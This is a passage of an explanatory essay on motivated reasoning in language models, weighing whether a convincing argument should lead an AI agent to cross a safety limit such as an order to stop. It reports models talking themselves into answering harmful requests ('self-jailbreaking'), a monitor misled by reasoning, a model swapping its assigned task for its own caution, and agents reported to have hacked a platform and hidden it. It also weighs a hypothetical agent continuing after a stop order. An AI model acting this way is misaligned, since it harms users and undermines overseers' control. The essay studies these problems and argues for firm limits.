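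For each training example, the model wrote 16 answers, and the researchers used the highest- and lowest-scoring ones to adjust it. The models usually reached the maximum reward within ten rounds. After training, the researchers gave each model written principles requiring the opposite behaviour. For example, the model that had learned to comply with harmful requests now had to consider the user's intent and the risks of answering, while a model that had learned to prefer immediate rewards had to favour later ones.

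As training progressed, the models followed these principles less often and found more ways to explain their violations. In one case, under the principles, the model should have chosen the option with the greatest long-term benefit. It chose the immediate reward instead, partly on the grounds that it might not need the delayed one in a year.

The paired settings are the best evidence that the reasoning was motivated. The same original model learned to argue for caution after one kind of training and for risk after another, even when this went against its written principles, so the merits of caution cannot explain both results.

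To measure the change, Howe and Carroll had Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite read the principles, the request and the model's reasoning, and score the reasoning from 1 (genuine) to 5 (fully motivated). The scores rose over training in all five settings. As a check, one of the researchers scored 50 examples from a single setting. The researcher's score matched Gemini's in 27 cases and was within one point of it in 46.

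This check shows that the judge applied the scale much as a person would, but not that the scale measures only motivated reasoning. The judge had access to what the principles required, and its scores closely tracked how often the models violated them, so it may have marked down some reasoning because of its conclusion. Howe and Carroll also ran each experiment only once and present the increase in charts, so its size is uncertain.

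The prompt may also have encouraged rationalisation. In the four settings about choices, it asked the model to say which answer it thought was right before working through the principles. When the researchers removed this step and told the models to follow the principles rigorously, the models obeyed more often. In most settings, however, obedience still declined over training and motivated reasoning still increased. The prompt therefore seems to have made the problem worse without causing it.

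Kunda described a similar effect in people. Those who expect to have to justify their judgments to others tend to be less biased, but only if they learn this before they see the evidence. A model may also benefit from considering its principles before it commits to an answer, although Howe and Carroll's two prompts differed in more than their order.

In the same study, a small monitoring model increasingly approved violations when it could read the reasoning, but caught the same violations when it saw only the answers.

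### Excuses after training on mathematics

Howe and Carroll deliberately rewarded behaviour that they would later forbid, but Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, found that models can learn to excuse harmful requests from training unrelated to harm. They took open-weight models that developers had trained to reason about mathematics, code or science and compared them with the same models before that training. The models had between 0.6 billion and 32 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

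The researchers gave the models 313 clearly harmful requests without disguising them. The models gave unsafe answers less than 5 percent of the time before the reasoning training and between 60 and 95 percent of the time afterwards. Even a mostly unhelpful answer counted as unsafe if it contained one useful detail. This strict scoring probably makes the later figures sound worse than they are, but it can't explain such a large increase.

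In many of these cases, the model made excuses for answering: the user might be a researcher or a security professional, the question might be hypothetical or for a story, answering might do some good, or the law might allow an exception. Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking because the model does to itself what an attacker would otherwise have to do. They used GPT-5 to find the excuses, and its labels agreed well with their own on 250 examples.

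Excuses appeared in roughly 20 to 60 percent of the unsafe answers, depending on the model, so they do not explain every unsafe answer. But the models could still usually recognise harmful requests. In more than 85 percent of the self-jailbreaking cases, the model's reasoning acknowledged that the request was harmful or illegal. When asked to classify the requests as safe or unsafe, the models were right 95 to 99 percent of the time.

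The source of the excuses is unclear. One of the model families, s1.1, learned to reason from only 1,000 examples, and Yong and Bach found none of the most common excuse phrases in them. Solving hard problems may teach a model to look for another interpretation whenever it gets stuck. This is useful in mathematics, but a model that treats a reason to refuse as another obstacle might look for a way around it too.

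Yong and Bach also examined the internal activity of the 7-billion-parameter s1.1 model. They found one direction that corresponded to compliance and another that corresponded to the perceived harmfulness of a request. Using 102 examples they had labelled by hand, they measured how far each excuse moved the activity along these directions. On average, compliance rose by 3.1 and perceived harmfulness fell by 2.9.

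These units mean little on their own, so for comparison, the researchers kept the reasoning before each excuse unchanged and had the model rewrite the excuse until it was no longer one. Compliance then changed by only −0.2 and perceived harmfulness by 0.1. In another test, they artificially increased perceived harmfulness just after an excuse, and the model refused more often.

The excuses therefore seem to have affected what the model did. They were not the only cause, because reasoning training had made the model much more inclined to comply even before it wrote any reasoning. Like Yudkowsky's clever arguer, the model started with a conclusion, but its arguments then strengthened its commitment to that conclusion.

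The problem was easy to reduce. Yong and Bach retrained the model from the start, adding 50 examples of careful reasoning about safety to the original 1,000. Its rate of unsafe answers fell from 80.2 to 4.9 percent, with no loss of performance on tests of mathematics and science. The rate for a similar model based on Llama fell from 81.7 to 8.1 percent.

The repair was less effective against deliberate attacks. On a separate collection of jailbreak attempts, the rate fell from 90.7 to 19.7 percent. For the Llama model, an alternative method that used the full set of safety examples did only slightly better than the one that used 50. Yong and Bach conclude that safety training needs examples of attacks as well as plainly harmful requests.

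About 37 percent of the repaired model's safe answers still had an excuse in the reasoning. The training had made the model less compliant overall, so it could suggest that the user might be a novelist and still refuse. The training improved the model's behaviour without making its reasoning sound.

### Leading models

Both sets of experiments used much smaller models than most people use, and the rates of harmful answers almost certainly do not carry over. Leading developers include safety in their reasoning training, whereas many of the models Yong and Bach tested had learned only to solve problems. If 50 examples can prevent most of the harm in a small model, a developer with far more safety data should be able to do at least as well.

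Kowal and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro was much less willing to argue for serious crimes when it reasoned more. Yong and Bach, however, cite research in which preventing open models from reasoning made them substantially safer. The effect of extra reasoning on safety probably depends on what a model has learned to do with it.

*Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) found that harmful lines of thought were rare in four current reasoning models. When a model's reasoning did become harmful, its final answer tended to become more harmful too. The models seldom considered a dangerous possibility and then rejected it. This suggests that they are safe mainly because they avoid such thoughts, and avoidance may be less reliable than the ability to examine a bad argument and reject it.

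The clearest sign of rationalisation in a leading model comes from a study of a different problem, whether models report what a source says even when they have reason to resist its content. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (October 2026) classified three leading models' chains of thought on what it calls opposing sources. Claude Sonnet argued that the source was misinformation and then departed from the task in 65.1 percent of its chains of thought, and in 96.7 percent of those on sensitive social topics. The other two models did this much less. On health and scientific misinformation, for example, their rates were between 1 and 19 percent, compared with about 85 percent for Claude.

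Claude may often have been right about the sources, and warning a user about misinformation is good practice. But it replaced the task with its own safety assessment, and someone who saw only the output might not realise this. Like the conflict that Howe and Carroll created, this one was between the model's instructions and its training, but here the model rationalised in favour of caution. Safety training can evidently give a model a fixed conclusion to rationalise, as well as prevent it from reaching a harmful one.

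Given these studies, leading models probably do not often talk themselves into answering plainly harmful requests, but they very likely still rationalise. To find out whether a particular model rationalises, a developer would need to create a conflict between the model's training and its instructions, then check whether the reasons it gives follow the evidence.

### Charitable readings and invented excuses

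Some of the excuses that Yong and Bach found resemble the charitable interpretation that a good assistant should give to requests. A programmer who asks how to kill a process wants to close a program, and a model that refused because of the word "kill" would be unhelpful. People also often phrase innocent requests badly or leave out their reasons.

A charitable reader picks the most likely meaning, given the words and context. Someone inventing an excuse picks a meaning because it permits the answer they already want to give. In the example of killing a process, the technical meaning is common and the surrounding words support it. The requests in Yong and Bach's experiment were explicit about the harm, and nothing in them suggested a novel or a security test.

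Under the earlier rule, a model decides whether to answer by weighing the benefit to honest users against the damage hostile ones could do. This helps explain why it isn't enough that a user might be a security professional. That possibility shows only that not everyone who sends the request means harm. If the damage from a hostile user would be 50 times the benefit to an honest one, answering does more good than harm only when fewer than about 2 percent of the people sending the request are hostile, and the model needs some reason to think that this is the case.

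Another way to tell reasoning from rationalisation is to check whether the assumption affects the answer. When asked about stealing customers' payment details from a shop, one of Yong and Bach's models assumed that the user was testing the shop's defences, but then described how to carry out the theft. The assumption served only to justify answering, since an answer based on it would have concentrated on how to protect the shop.

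A model can also make the opposite mistake and rationalise its way to a refusal. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025), another paper on self-jailbreaking, gives examples of thoughts that could correct an excuse, such as "I can't just assume the user has good intentions". That is sensible when a request is plainly harmful. But some of the other examples involve imagining the worst thing someone could do with the answer, and almost any useful information has some harmful use. A model that did this every time would be refusing because it had imagined a criminal, with no more evidence than when it complies because it has imagined a researcher.

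When a request really is ambiguous, the model can often ask what the user means. Suppose an operator types "stop" while an agent is moving files. The agent might reasonably be unsure whether this means the current step or the whole job, and it can pause both and ask. If it instead decides, with nothing in the conversation to suggest it, that the operator meant "stop when you have finished", it has invented an excuse to keep going.

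## Whether a good argument should be enough to change what a model does

Careful reasoning might help a model notice that it is inventing an excuse, but it may not settle what the model should do when it can find nothing wrong with an argument for crossing a safety limit. Suppose an operator tells an agent to stop partway through reorganising a company's files. The agent has just read a document saying that the payroll records are half moved, that stopping now will corrupt them and leave 4,000 employees unpaid, and that the operator knows none of this. The agent checks what it can, and every step of the argument seems right.

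### The argument for yielding

The case for acting on the document runs as follows:

1. A rational agent acts on the best reasons it knows.
2. The argument for continuing is the best reason this agent knows.
3. So the agent should continue.

The view that a good argument should be enough is appealing because the alternative looks like dogmatism. We usually think less of someone who admits they cannot fault an argument and then ignores it. Developers also want models to follow arguments, since a model that did not would be useless for mathematics or medicine.

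The problem with this argument is that "reasons" can be read broadly or narrowly. Read broadly, an agent's reasons include what it knows about its own reliability, who wrote the document, and what will happen if the document is wrong. The first premise is then plausible, but the agent's failure to find a mistake does not establish the second. If we count only the merits of continuing and stopping, the second premise may well be true, but the first is false, because people often have good reason not to act on their own view of the merits.

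### Reasons not to act on a reason

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave the standard account of such cases in *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975). In one of his examples, Ann must decide by midnight whether to make a complicated investment. She turns it down because she is too tired to trust her judgment, not because she thinks it is a bad investment. Her tiredness is no evidence against the investment, but it is a reason not to act on whatever she would conclude about it that night. Raz called this an exclusionary reason, a reason not to act on certain other reasons.

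Raz thought orders work the same way. In one example, an officer orders a soldier, Jeremy, to take a tradesman's van. A friend gives Jeremy strong reasons to disobey. Jeremy accepts that his friend may be right, but thinks it isn't his place to act on those reasons. Most people would want to know more about the army before agreeing that he should obey.

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Raz later proposed that, roughly, someone has authority over you if you would do better at what you already have reason to do by following their directives than by judging each case yourself. On this test, an order to stop excludes the agent's own assessment only if agents that obey such orders make fewer or less serious mistakes than agents that decide for themselves. Whether they do is partly a question about error rates, and the answer could differ between agents.

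An exclusionary reason can also have exceptions, but they must be chosen carefully. Raz distinguished clear mistakes from great ones with the example of adding up some thirty numbers. If exactly one number has a decimal fraction, a whole-number total is clearly wrong, though perhaps only slightly. A total that is wrong by thousands may look fine until someone adds the numbers again. An agent could have an exception for clear mistakes, such as a stop command that names a different job, without reconsidering whether stopping is a good idea. An exception for great harms, like the harm the payroll document appeals to, would make the agent work out the consequences of stopping every time, which is the judgment the rule was meant to replace.

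Some philosophers doubt that reasons of this type exclude anything. Stephen Perry argued in 1989 that they may only tell us to give some considerations less weight. The difference hardly matters for Ann, but it matters for a model, because an attacker can keep strengthening an argument, and a strong enough argument can prevail even when it is given less weight.

### Rejecting a premise without finding the flaw

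Raz's account applies even if the agent believes the document. The British philosopher G. E. Moore's reply to scepticism offers a reason not to believe it. David Hume's principles about knowledge seemed to imply that nobody can know that an ordinary object exists. In lectures from 1910–11, Moore replied that he did know that the pencil in front of him existed, so at least one of the principles was false. In a later essay, "Four Forms of Scepticism", he identified four assumptions behind a similar argument by Bertrand Russell and found that he was more certain that the pencil existed than he was of any one of them.

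Probability theory supports this kind of reply. If premises *A*₁ to *A*ₙ together guarantee a conclusion *C*, then

P(*C*) ≥ P(*A*₁ and *A*₂ and … and *A*ₙ).

Suppose the agent thinks there is a 1 percent chance that it should defy an authorised order to stop. The document argues that it should, using four independent premises that each seem 95 percent likely, so all four together seem about 81 percent likely. The agent has to change either the 1 percent or the 81 percent estimate, but the argument doesn't show which. The agent may reasonably lower its confidence in the premises before it knows where the mistake is.

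But Moore's reply could be used carelessly to defend any prejudice. A slaveholder in 1800 could have been more certain that slavery was permissible than of any premise an abolitionist offered. The reply is only as good as the source of the confidence. Moore was confident about the pencil because he could see it, whereas a model's confidence that it should stop when told to comes largely from training, and a developer could train equal confidence into something false. The agent, or the developer on its behalf, therefore needs an independent reason to trust the limit more than the argument.

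### How often a convincing case is sound

One such ground is how rarely a convincing case for crossing a limit turns out to be right. Call a case sound if crossing the limit really would be the right thing to do. Let *s* be the share of cases that are sound, *t* the chance that the model finds a sound case convincing, and *f* the chance that it finds an unsound one convincing. The probability that a convincing case is sound is

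*st* / ( *st* + (1 − *s*)*f* ).

Suppose 1 in 1,000 arguments is sound, and the model finds 90 percent of sound arguments and 5 percent of unsound ones convincing. Out of a million arguments, it would be convinced by 900 of the 1,000 sound ones and 49,950 of the 999,000 unsound ones. Only 900 of the 50,850 convincing arguments, or about 1.8 percent, would therefore be sound.

This model is a good judge of arguments. When it is convinced, the odds that a case is sound are multiplied by 18. Most models' willingness to argue for a claim is much weaker evidence. But this model is still wrong 98 percent of the time when it is convinced, because unsound cases are so much more common than sound ones.

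The result depends heavily on the figures, which are only illustrative. The table keeps *t* at 90 percent and varies the other two:

| Share of cases that are sound | 5% of unsound cases convince | 1% convince | 0.1% convince |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.8% | 8.3% | 47% |
| 1 in 100 | 15% | 48% | 90% |
| 1 in 10 | 67% | 91% | 99% |

The argument for firmness is clearly weaker when a model is almost never fooled. It is also weaker when a developer has drawn a limit so badly that one request in ten deserves an exception, because a convincing case is then probably sound even if 5 percent of unsound cases fool the model.

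Even when an argument is probably sound, it may not justify crossing a limit, because the possible loss is often much larger than the possible good. Let *G* be the good done by crossing the limit when the case is sound, and *L* the loss when it is not. Crossing is worthwhile when the odds that the case is sound are greater than *L*/*G*. In the original example the odds are about 1 to 55, so the good would have to be more than 55 times the loss. For help with a biological weapon, the loss is far larger than the good. If it were 100 times as large, the expected good would only equal the expected loss, even at the odds of 100 to 1 in the bottom right cell of the table.

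Sometimes stopping could do more harm than continuing. If the payroll document is right, 4,000 people will go unpaid if the agent stops, while continuing for another minute might do very little harm. But the agent can also stop and tell the operator about the payroll, which secures most of the benefit if the document is right and avoids most of the harm if it is wrong. The case for acting alone is strongest when nobody can answer in time, so a person who wants to manipulate an agent has an obvious motive to claim that nobody can.

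The 5 percent figure also covers only a single attempt, and an attacker can try many arguments and keep whichever works. If each attempt independently has a 5 percent chance of convincing the model, the chance that at least one of 50 succeeds is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 percent. An honest person with one sound case succeeds 90 percent of the time, so the fact that the model was convinced is almost no evidence of which of them it is dealing with. Real attempts are not fully independent, and a developer who keeps logs can detect repeated attempts, but a model with access only to the current conversation cannot.

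### How easily models give way

Nobody has measured *f* for leading models and real safety limits. A related study in *Scientific Reports* examined how seven models handled false claims over long conversations. According to University of Arizona News' *Study*, a press release from September 2026, GPT-3.5 was the most likely to reaffirm misinformation when a conversation repeated false statements, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the least likely. All seven did worse on obscure topics. An attacker chooses the topic, so a model's average error rate may understate how often it fails under attack.

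The researchers also found that some models accepted a false statement at one point in a conversation and rejected it at another. Marvin Slepian, the senior author, warned that a person who relied on such a model for a critical decision might act or not "based simply on chance". If an agent wavered in this way, whether an argument convinced it would depend partly on when it decided.

Another test used increasingly argumentative prompts, and DeepSeek-R1 ranked as the most persuadable. This was mostly because it tended to answer sarcastically and the researchers could not reliably interpret the sarcasm, so the ranking means little. All seven models are old, with GPT-3.5 dating from 2022 and the newest, DeepSeek-R1, from January 2025. Agreeing with a false statement is also much less serious than acting on it.

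Wharton researchers found that basic persuasion techniques that influence people can also get models to comply with requests they should refuse (Penn Today, *How basic persuasion can bypass AI safeguards*, 2026). An appeal that works for reasons unrelated to its merits raises *f* without raising *t*.

Encouragingly, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 also corrected their errors in the Arizona study every time they had a second chance. A model that resisted all pressure would presumably have kept its mistakes.

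### People who decline to be convinced

People face the same problem, and some have defended not following arguments wherever they lead. Scott Alexander's *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013) begins with a friend in business who complained that potential hires lacked "the basic skill of believing arguments". The friend thought that anyone with a valid argument for something should accept the conclusion, however unpopular or inconvenient.

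Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, thought most people were wise to lack this skill. He had read Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around cosmic catastrophes, and found him obviously correct. Then he read the rebuttals and found those obviously correct, and so on through the replies. He concluded that he could not tell good arguments from bad ones in ancient history, where he was no expert. In the notation above, his *t* and *f* were about equal, so being convinced gave him no information, and he relied on what professional historians believed.

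He applied this policy only to carefully constructed arguments in fields he knew little about, and otherwise trusted his own reasoning. The same limit works reasonably well for models. When a programmer argues that a model's code has a bug, the model can check the argument by running the code. But the document about the payroll makes claims about the company, the operator and the future, and the agent cannot check most of them.

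In *Galaxy brain resistance* (Buterin, 2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, evaluates styles of argument rather than fields. He asks how easily each style can be misused to justify something you had already decided on for other reasons. He compares this to requiring scientific theories to be falsifiable, because a style of argument that could support any conclusion gives no support to the one it reaches. His examples include arguing that a technology is inevitable, so you may as well build it yourself, and planning to gain power now and do good with it later. Either can excuse almost any action, because the promised benefit is too distant or too vague for anyone to check in time.

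Buterin recommends holding to fixed principles and arranging your incentives so that you have less to gain from a bad conclusion. Developers can easily overlook the second suggestion when they apply this advice to models. An agent rewarded in training for finishing tasks will probably give too much weight to arguments for finishing. Developers can forbid it to continue after a stop order, but they could also give it full credit in training for stopping.

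His test also counts against some arguments for caution. Almost any refusal can be defended by citing some imaginable misuse, and leading models can already rationalise refusals this way. A limit is hard to abuse only if it is narrow enough for people to see when a model has stretched it.

### Fixed limits can be wrong

Alexander saw a drawback in his own policy. He thought that people who follow arguments to their conclusions are more likely to become cranks or terrorists, but that they are also the ones who discover that something everybody accepts is wrong. If every model refused to let arguments change its behavior, no model would act on such a discovery.

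Developers will certainly get some limits wrong, because they write rules before they know what situations will arise. A rule in a widely used model applies in millions of conversations at once, so a bad one does widespread damage. A bad argument can do the same. A document that persuades one copy of a model to ignore a stop order will probably persuade the other copies too, and people can copy a document much faster than a developer can change a rule.

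A further objection is that the case for firmness is itself an argument, so a model that distrusts convincing arguments should distrust this one too. But the calculation applied only to arguments for crossing a limit, where sound cases are rare and mistakes are serious. Staying within a limit is usually less drastic and easier to reverse. People can also examine the argument for it at leisure, before any agent has to decide, which they cannot do with a document that turns up in the middle of a task.

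Developers can correct a model by retraining it, even if no argument in a conversation would change what it does. The deepest worry about such a model, that a mind closed to argument cannot be corrected, is nearly true of people, because others can change their convictions mainly by talking to them. But a model that anyone could argue out of its limits would be harder to correct, since someone could also argue it out of accepting the correction.

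This answer makes the developers responsible for finding out when a limit is wrong, but the model may be the first to encounter the evidence. If the model dismisses every argument against a limit as an attack, the developers won't hear about that evidence.

### Open beliefs, fixed actions

A natural response is to let arguments change what the model believes but not whether it takes certain actions. The agent may conclude that the document is right, tell the operator so, and stop anyway. Anthropic adopted this position in the constitution for Claude that it published in January 2026, which includes a short list of absolute prohibitions. If Claude encounters or comes up with a seemingly compelling argument for breaking one of them, it may say that the argument is interesting and plausible, but it should still decline.

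The policy is coherent because Raz's exclusionary reasons restrict which reasons someone acts on, not what they may think about. Ann can still study the investment all evening. The policy also fits the figures in the example, where finding a case convincing should raise a model's estimate that the case is sound from 0.1 to 1.8 percent. That increase is worth reporting but far too small to act on.

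Holding firm does the most harm when the argument is sound. In the example, a firm model passes up 900 good exceptions per million cases to avoid 49,950 bad ones. That tradeoff is very favorable overall, but it doesn't help the people in those 900 cases. The model may even be able to detect that its refusal is probably harming them, which is more uncomfortable than if it had no way to tell.

Beliefs and actions may also be hard to keep apart. A model that has come to think a limit is wrong may start to read it narrowly, or help a user cross it in small steps that each seem allowed. Yong and Bach found that a small reasoning model's excuses measurably pushed it towards complying. After retraining, however, the same model often refused even though its reasoning still contained an excuse. So at least one small model can separate the two, and training can strengthen that separation. It is unknown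 whether the separation would hold in an agent that worked for days and kept returning to the same argument.

A model's beliefs can also affect the world through other people. An agent that obeys every stop order but tells thousands of users that such orders are wrong might weaken human control more than one that ignores a single order. The model should answer honestly when a curious user asks about stop orders, but it seems reasonable for it not to campaign against them.

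Rules that hold regardless of argument work best as prohibitions. A model can obey any number of prohibitions at once by declining to act, but two duties to prevent harm can conflict and force it to choose. Declining can still cause harm, as when an agent stops halfway through moving payroll records. This is a reason for developers to design tasks so that an agent can stop safely at any point.

### Where OpenAI and Microsoft draw the line

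OpenAI's Model Spec has two kinds of fixed limits. The first kind, the red-line principles in the October 2025 edition, are mainly promises by the company. Under them, its models should never facilitate the gravest harms, such as terrorism, weapons of mass destruction or mass surveillance, and humanity should control how AI is used and how its behaviour is shaped. The second kind are rules that bind the model itself. OpenAI describes these as mostly prohibitions that no user or developer can override, covering conduct that could contribute to catastrophic risks or direct physical harm, break the law or undermine the chain of command. It tries to keep these rules few because each one restricts what people can do with the model.

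OpenAI also considers whether a capable enough model could work out the right behaviour from the instruction "be helpful and safe" alone. It accepts that this could work in fields with objective measures of success, such as mathematics, but argues that intelligence alone does not determine how to weigh one value against another. If that instruction were the only rule, people would have no way to debate what a model should refuse, and the model would decide.

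OpenAI's argument for firmness differs from the one based on error rates, and in one respect it is stronger. The error-rate argument weakens as models get better at judging arguments. OpenAI's argument would still hold for a model that was never fooled, because people would still have lost the ability to see a rule, dispute it and change it. But it supports public rules that people can revise, and a developer could write exceptions into such rules, so it does not show that a limit should be absolute.

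Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models on 14 September 2026 and opened it to public comment for six weeks. *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (Gibson, 2026) lists the code's red lines, which rule out help with cyberattacks and mass harm, deception that evades human oversight, and any resistance to correction or shutdown by authorised people. Users and operators cannot override these red lines.

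Microsoft's draft code of conduct deals with the agent's situation more directly than OpenAI's red-line principles do. Hennis reports in *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* (2026) that a model must fail at its task if success would meaningfully violate the code. After an agreed stopping point, it may not continue or restart without fresh authorisation. According to Reuters' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026), Microsoft AI's chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, explained the urgency by citing an incident in July, when about 700 OpenAI agents hacked the software platform Hugging Face and at times tried to hide what they had done.

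Hennis describes another clause, under which web pages, files and messages from other AI systems carry no authority by default. The agent would then not treat instructions in the payroll document as orders, but it could still be persuaded by the document's arguments, which need no authority to be convincing. The protection against persuasion comes from the rule on shutdown, which applies whatever the agent believes.

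The case for fixing these limits is stronger for some than for others. Almost nobody has a sound reason to ask for help with a weapon of mass destruction, so the top row of the table applies, if anything too generously. But security staff routinely write exploit code, which takes advantage of a flaw in software, to test their own systems. Gibson reports that the draft's rule on cyberattacks allows no exceptions. If that rule covers authorised testing, sound exceptions will be common, and Microsoft would be giving up a good deal of useful work to keep the rule easy to state. The damage a capable model could do might still justify the rule, but the argument that exceptions are rare would not.

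Neither OpenAI nor Microsoft claims that its models already behave as its document describes. OpenAI admits that training can lag behind the Spec or teach something inconsistent with it. When Microsoft published its draft, it was not yet using it in training. It plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

Even an absolute rule leaves some questions for the model to judge. Microsoft's rule concerns shutdown by authorised people, so an attacker who cannot argue against the rule can argue that it does not apply, for instance by claiming that someone has stolen the operator's account and the order to stop is fake. Sometimes that claim will be true. The agent can handle it more easily than the payroll argument, because it can check the company's systems to confirm who sent the order and pause its work while it waits.

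## Ways to keep balanced reasoning without justifications on demand

A fixed limit can stop an agent from acting on a bad argument, but most requests aren't close to such a limit. For these, developers need other ways to keep a model from substituting skilled argument for its judgment about what is right.

### A verdict before the brief

One measure is for the model to work out its own answer to a question before it writes the case for one side at a user's request, and to keep the two separate. A student who only wants a speech doesn't need to see the model's own answer, but she should get an honest one if she asks.

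Models seem able to argue for an assigned side without losing their own judgment. In *Advising or Convincing?* (2026), Pradhan, Fore and colleagues put 220 contested questions to six models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. They made each model choose a side, then asked it in fresh conversations for the best argument for each side. All six argued both sides at nearly full strength, whichever side they had chosen. In the three open-weight models, a probe could still detect the model's own choice from its internal activity while it argued. *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (2026) similarly found that a model's internal judgment stayed readable when a new instruction changed the verdict it stated.

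A model's verdict is less reliable when the model has just read arguments, a problem it can avoid by forming the verdict first. In *Bias in the Mirror* (Rennard, Xypolopoulos and Vazirgiannis, 2025), models rated their agreement with a statement from −10 to 10, read a debate on it between two copies of themselves, and rated it again. GPT-4's rating moved by 2.5 points on average, compared with 1.1 when the researchers only reworded the statement. It moved further, by 3.4 points, when they made the copy defending its original view argue badly, which is a worse reason to change a rating than a good debate. These models are old, and they varied widely, from almost no movement to nearly nine points. Still, GPT-4o's ratings of Putin also shifted toward the view in whatever essay it had just written.

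A model can also reach its verdict too early. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) defines early commitment as settling on a verdict in the first third of the analysis, before examining the other side. A model that does this spends the rest of its reasoning defending that verdict, like Yudkowsky's clever arguer. It should examine both sides before reaching a verdict, and preferably consider a neutrally worded version of the question, because the user's wording may reveal which answer they want.

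The main difficulty with this measure is that developers often don't want a model to give verdicts on questions of value. Claude Sonnet 5 and Meta's Muse Glimmer gave none in about 88 percent of their replies on public policy. Withholding a verdict can be right, but it can also hide a model's leanings. When the researchers forced a choice, Muse took a strong position on 73 percent of the policy questions and Sonnet on only 4 percent.

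A hidden view does more harm in advice than in a brief. Users described a question to the six models, mentioned which way they leaned and asked for help thinking it through. The replies criticised the user's position one-sidedly 46 percent of the time when the model had chosen the other side, and 16 percent when it agreed. In 85 percent of the critical replies, the model did not disclose that it had a view. Models can evidently keep their verdicts out of a brief when told to argue a side, but they do not reliably do so when giving advice. A model should disclose to the user when its own view is shaping its advice.

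### Labels and replies

A brief can mislead anyone who doesn't know that someone requested it. Pradhan and colleagues showed two AI classifiers the briefs without the requests, and the classifiers marked 99 percent as stating the model's own view. Human readers might judge differently, but a stranger who finds a brief online has no more information than the classifiers did.

A model can reduce this risk by heading the text with something like "The case for a wealth tax, written on request" and adding a short version of the best reply. The label alone may have little effect. Pradhan and colleagues cite research in which warning people that a system was sycophantic (inclined to flatter and agree) changed their opinion of the system but did not reliably reduce its influence on them.

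The evidence for the reply is better, although it comes from a different task. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a weaker model judged a stronger model's solutions to programming and logic problems. In three of five pairings, adding a critic to the solver's defence made the judge more accurate, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. One independent critique gave nearly all of the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. This is encouraging for a short reply at the end of a brief, but the critic in these experiments was free to agree with the solver, and the judge could check the critic's objections against the problem. A model that has just written a persuasive essay may write a weak reply, and the reader often cannot check it.

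Attaching a reply to everything would also create false balance. An essay arguing that human activity is warming the climate, for example, does not need a paragraph arguing the opposite. Users can delete both the label and the reply, so developers should still train models to use only true claims in the brief itself.

### What the output would do

Labeling dangerous instructions does not make them safer. Developers have usually relied on refusals to keep models from giving such instructions, but a model that decides whether to refuse based on how a request sounds will often make the wrong decision. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes a case in which OpenAI's o3 fully answered a technical request but refused a blunter request for the same information.

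OpenAI trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, with a method that scores the answer instead of the apparent intent of the question. The reward for an answer is

*r* = *h* × *s*,

where *h* is its helpfulness and *s* is how well it keeps to the safety policy, both between 0 and 1. Suppose a user asks something that could serve either research or an attack. A complete answer might have *h* = 1 but *s* = 0, so it earns nothing. A bare refusal is perfectly safe but nearly useless, so it might earn 0.1. A general explanation without the dangerous details might earn 0.6. The model therefore learns to help as much as the policy allows. Helpfulness includes explaining a refusal and suggesting alternatives, so the model also has a reason to refuse well.

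To test the method, OpenAI trained two versions of a model that differed only in whether their safety training used refusals or safe completions. Reviewers of answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour rated 90 percent of the safe-completion answers as safe, compared with 87 percent of the refusal-trained answers. They found the safe-completion answer more helpful in 53 percent of comparisons and the refusal-trained answer in 30 percent. This gives some idea of how much refusal training reduces helpfulness without any gain in safety, although the prompts came from people with both good and bad purposes.

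The method also made mistakes less serious. Of the unsafe answers GPT-5 Thinking gave to questions about biological risks, 15 percent could have done moderate or severe harm, compared with 43 percent of o3's. The two models differ in many other ways, so the training method may not explain all of the improvement. Later work such as *ALTSTEER* (2026) keeps a firm line between answering and refusing, but aims to make refusals more constructive.

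Safe completions work best when the danger comes from specific details. A weapon recipe is much less useful without quantities, but a speech against shutdown has no equivalent detail to remove. The speech's effect depends on who reads it, whether they know it is one-sided, and what they can do afterwards. A reward model given only the prompt and the answer has little information about any of this. For agents, safety also depends on the files they move and the messages they send. OpenAI tested the method on prompts from ChatGPT, so the results provide little evidence about agents.

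### Reasoning from written rules

Safe completions build on deliberative alignment, a method that Guan and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in December 2024 and that the company used for its o1 and o3 models. Developers give a reasoning model a request and the relevant safety rules, tell it to consult the rules, and record its reasoning and answer. A second model filters out examples with unsafe answers. The developers then remove the rules from the remaining examples' requests and train the reasoning model on these examples, so it learns to recall and apply the rules unprompted. They then train it further with reinforcement learning.

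A model trained this way can reason from the published rule as well as the argument it is given, and people can compare its reasoning with that rule. But it may also learn to look for loopholes in rules. Yong and Bach found that small reasoning models' excuses included the idea that the law might allow an exception.

The behaviour of o3 shows a simpler problem. According to Yuan and colleagues, OpenAI's earlier policy depended on whether a prompt sought, or too closely resembled, advice or instructions for wrongdoing. If a model applies such a rule faithfully, its response will depend on wording, so a polite request can get through without any clever argument. OpenAI replaced this test with one based on whether the answer would materially lower the barrier to harm. Rewording a request is less effective against the new test, but the model has to use more judgment, which gives it more room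 to rationalise. Legislators face the same choice, because broad standards are harder to evade than precise rules but easier to stretch.

How much a model stretches its rules probably depends on the rest of its training. Howe and Carroll's models learned to explain away their principles, but only after training had rewarded them for violating those principles. Deliberative alignment, by contrast, rewards a model for following its rules. The danger is greatest where another reward conflicts with the rules, as when developers also train an agent to finish its tasks.

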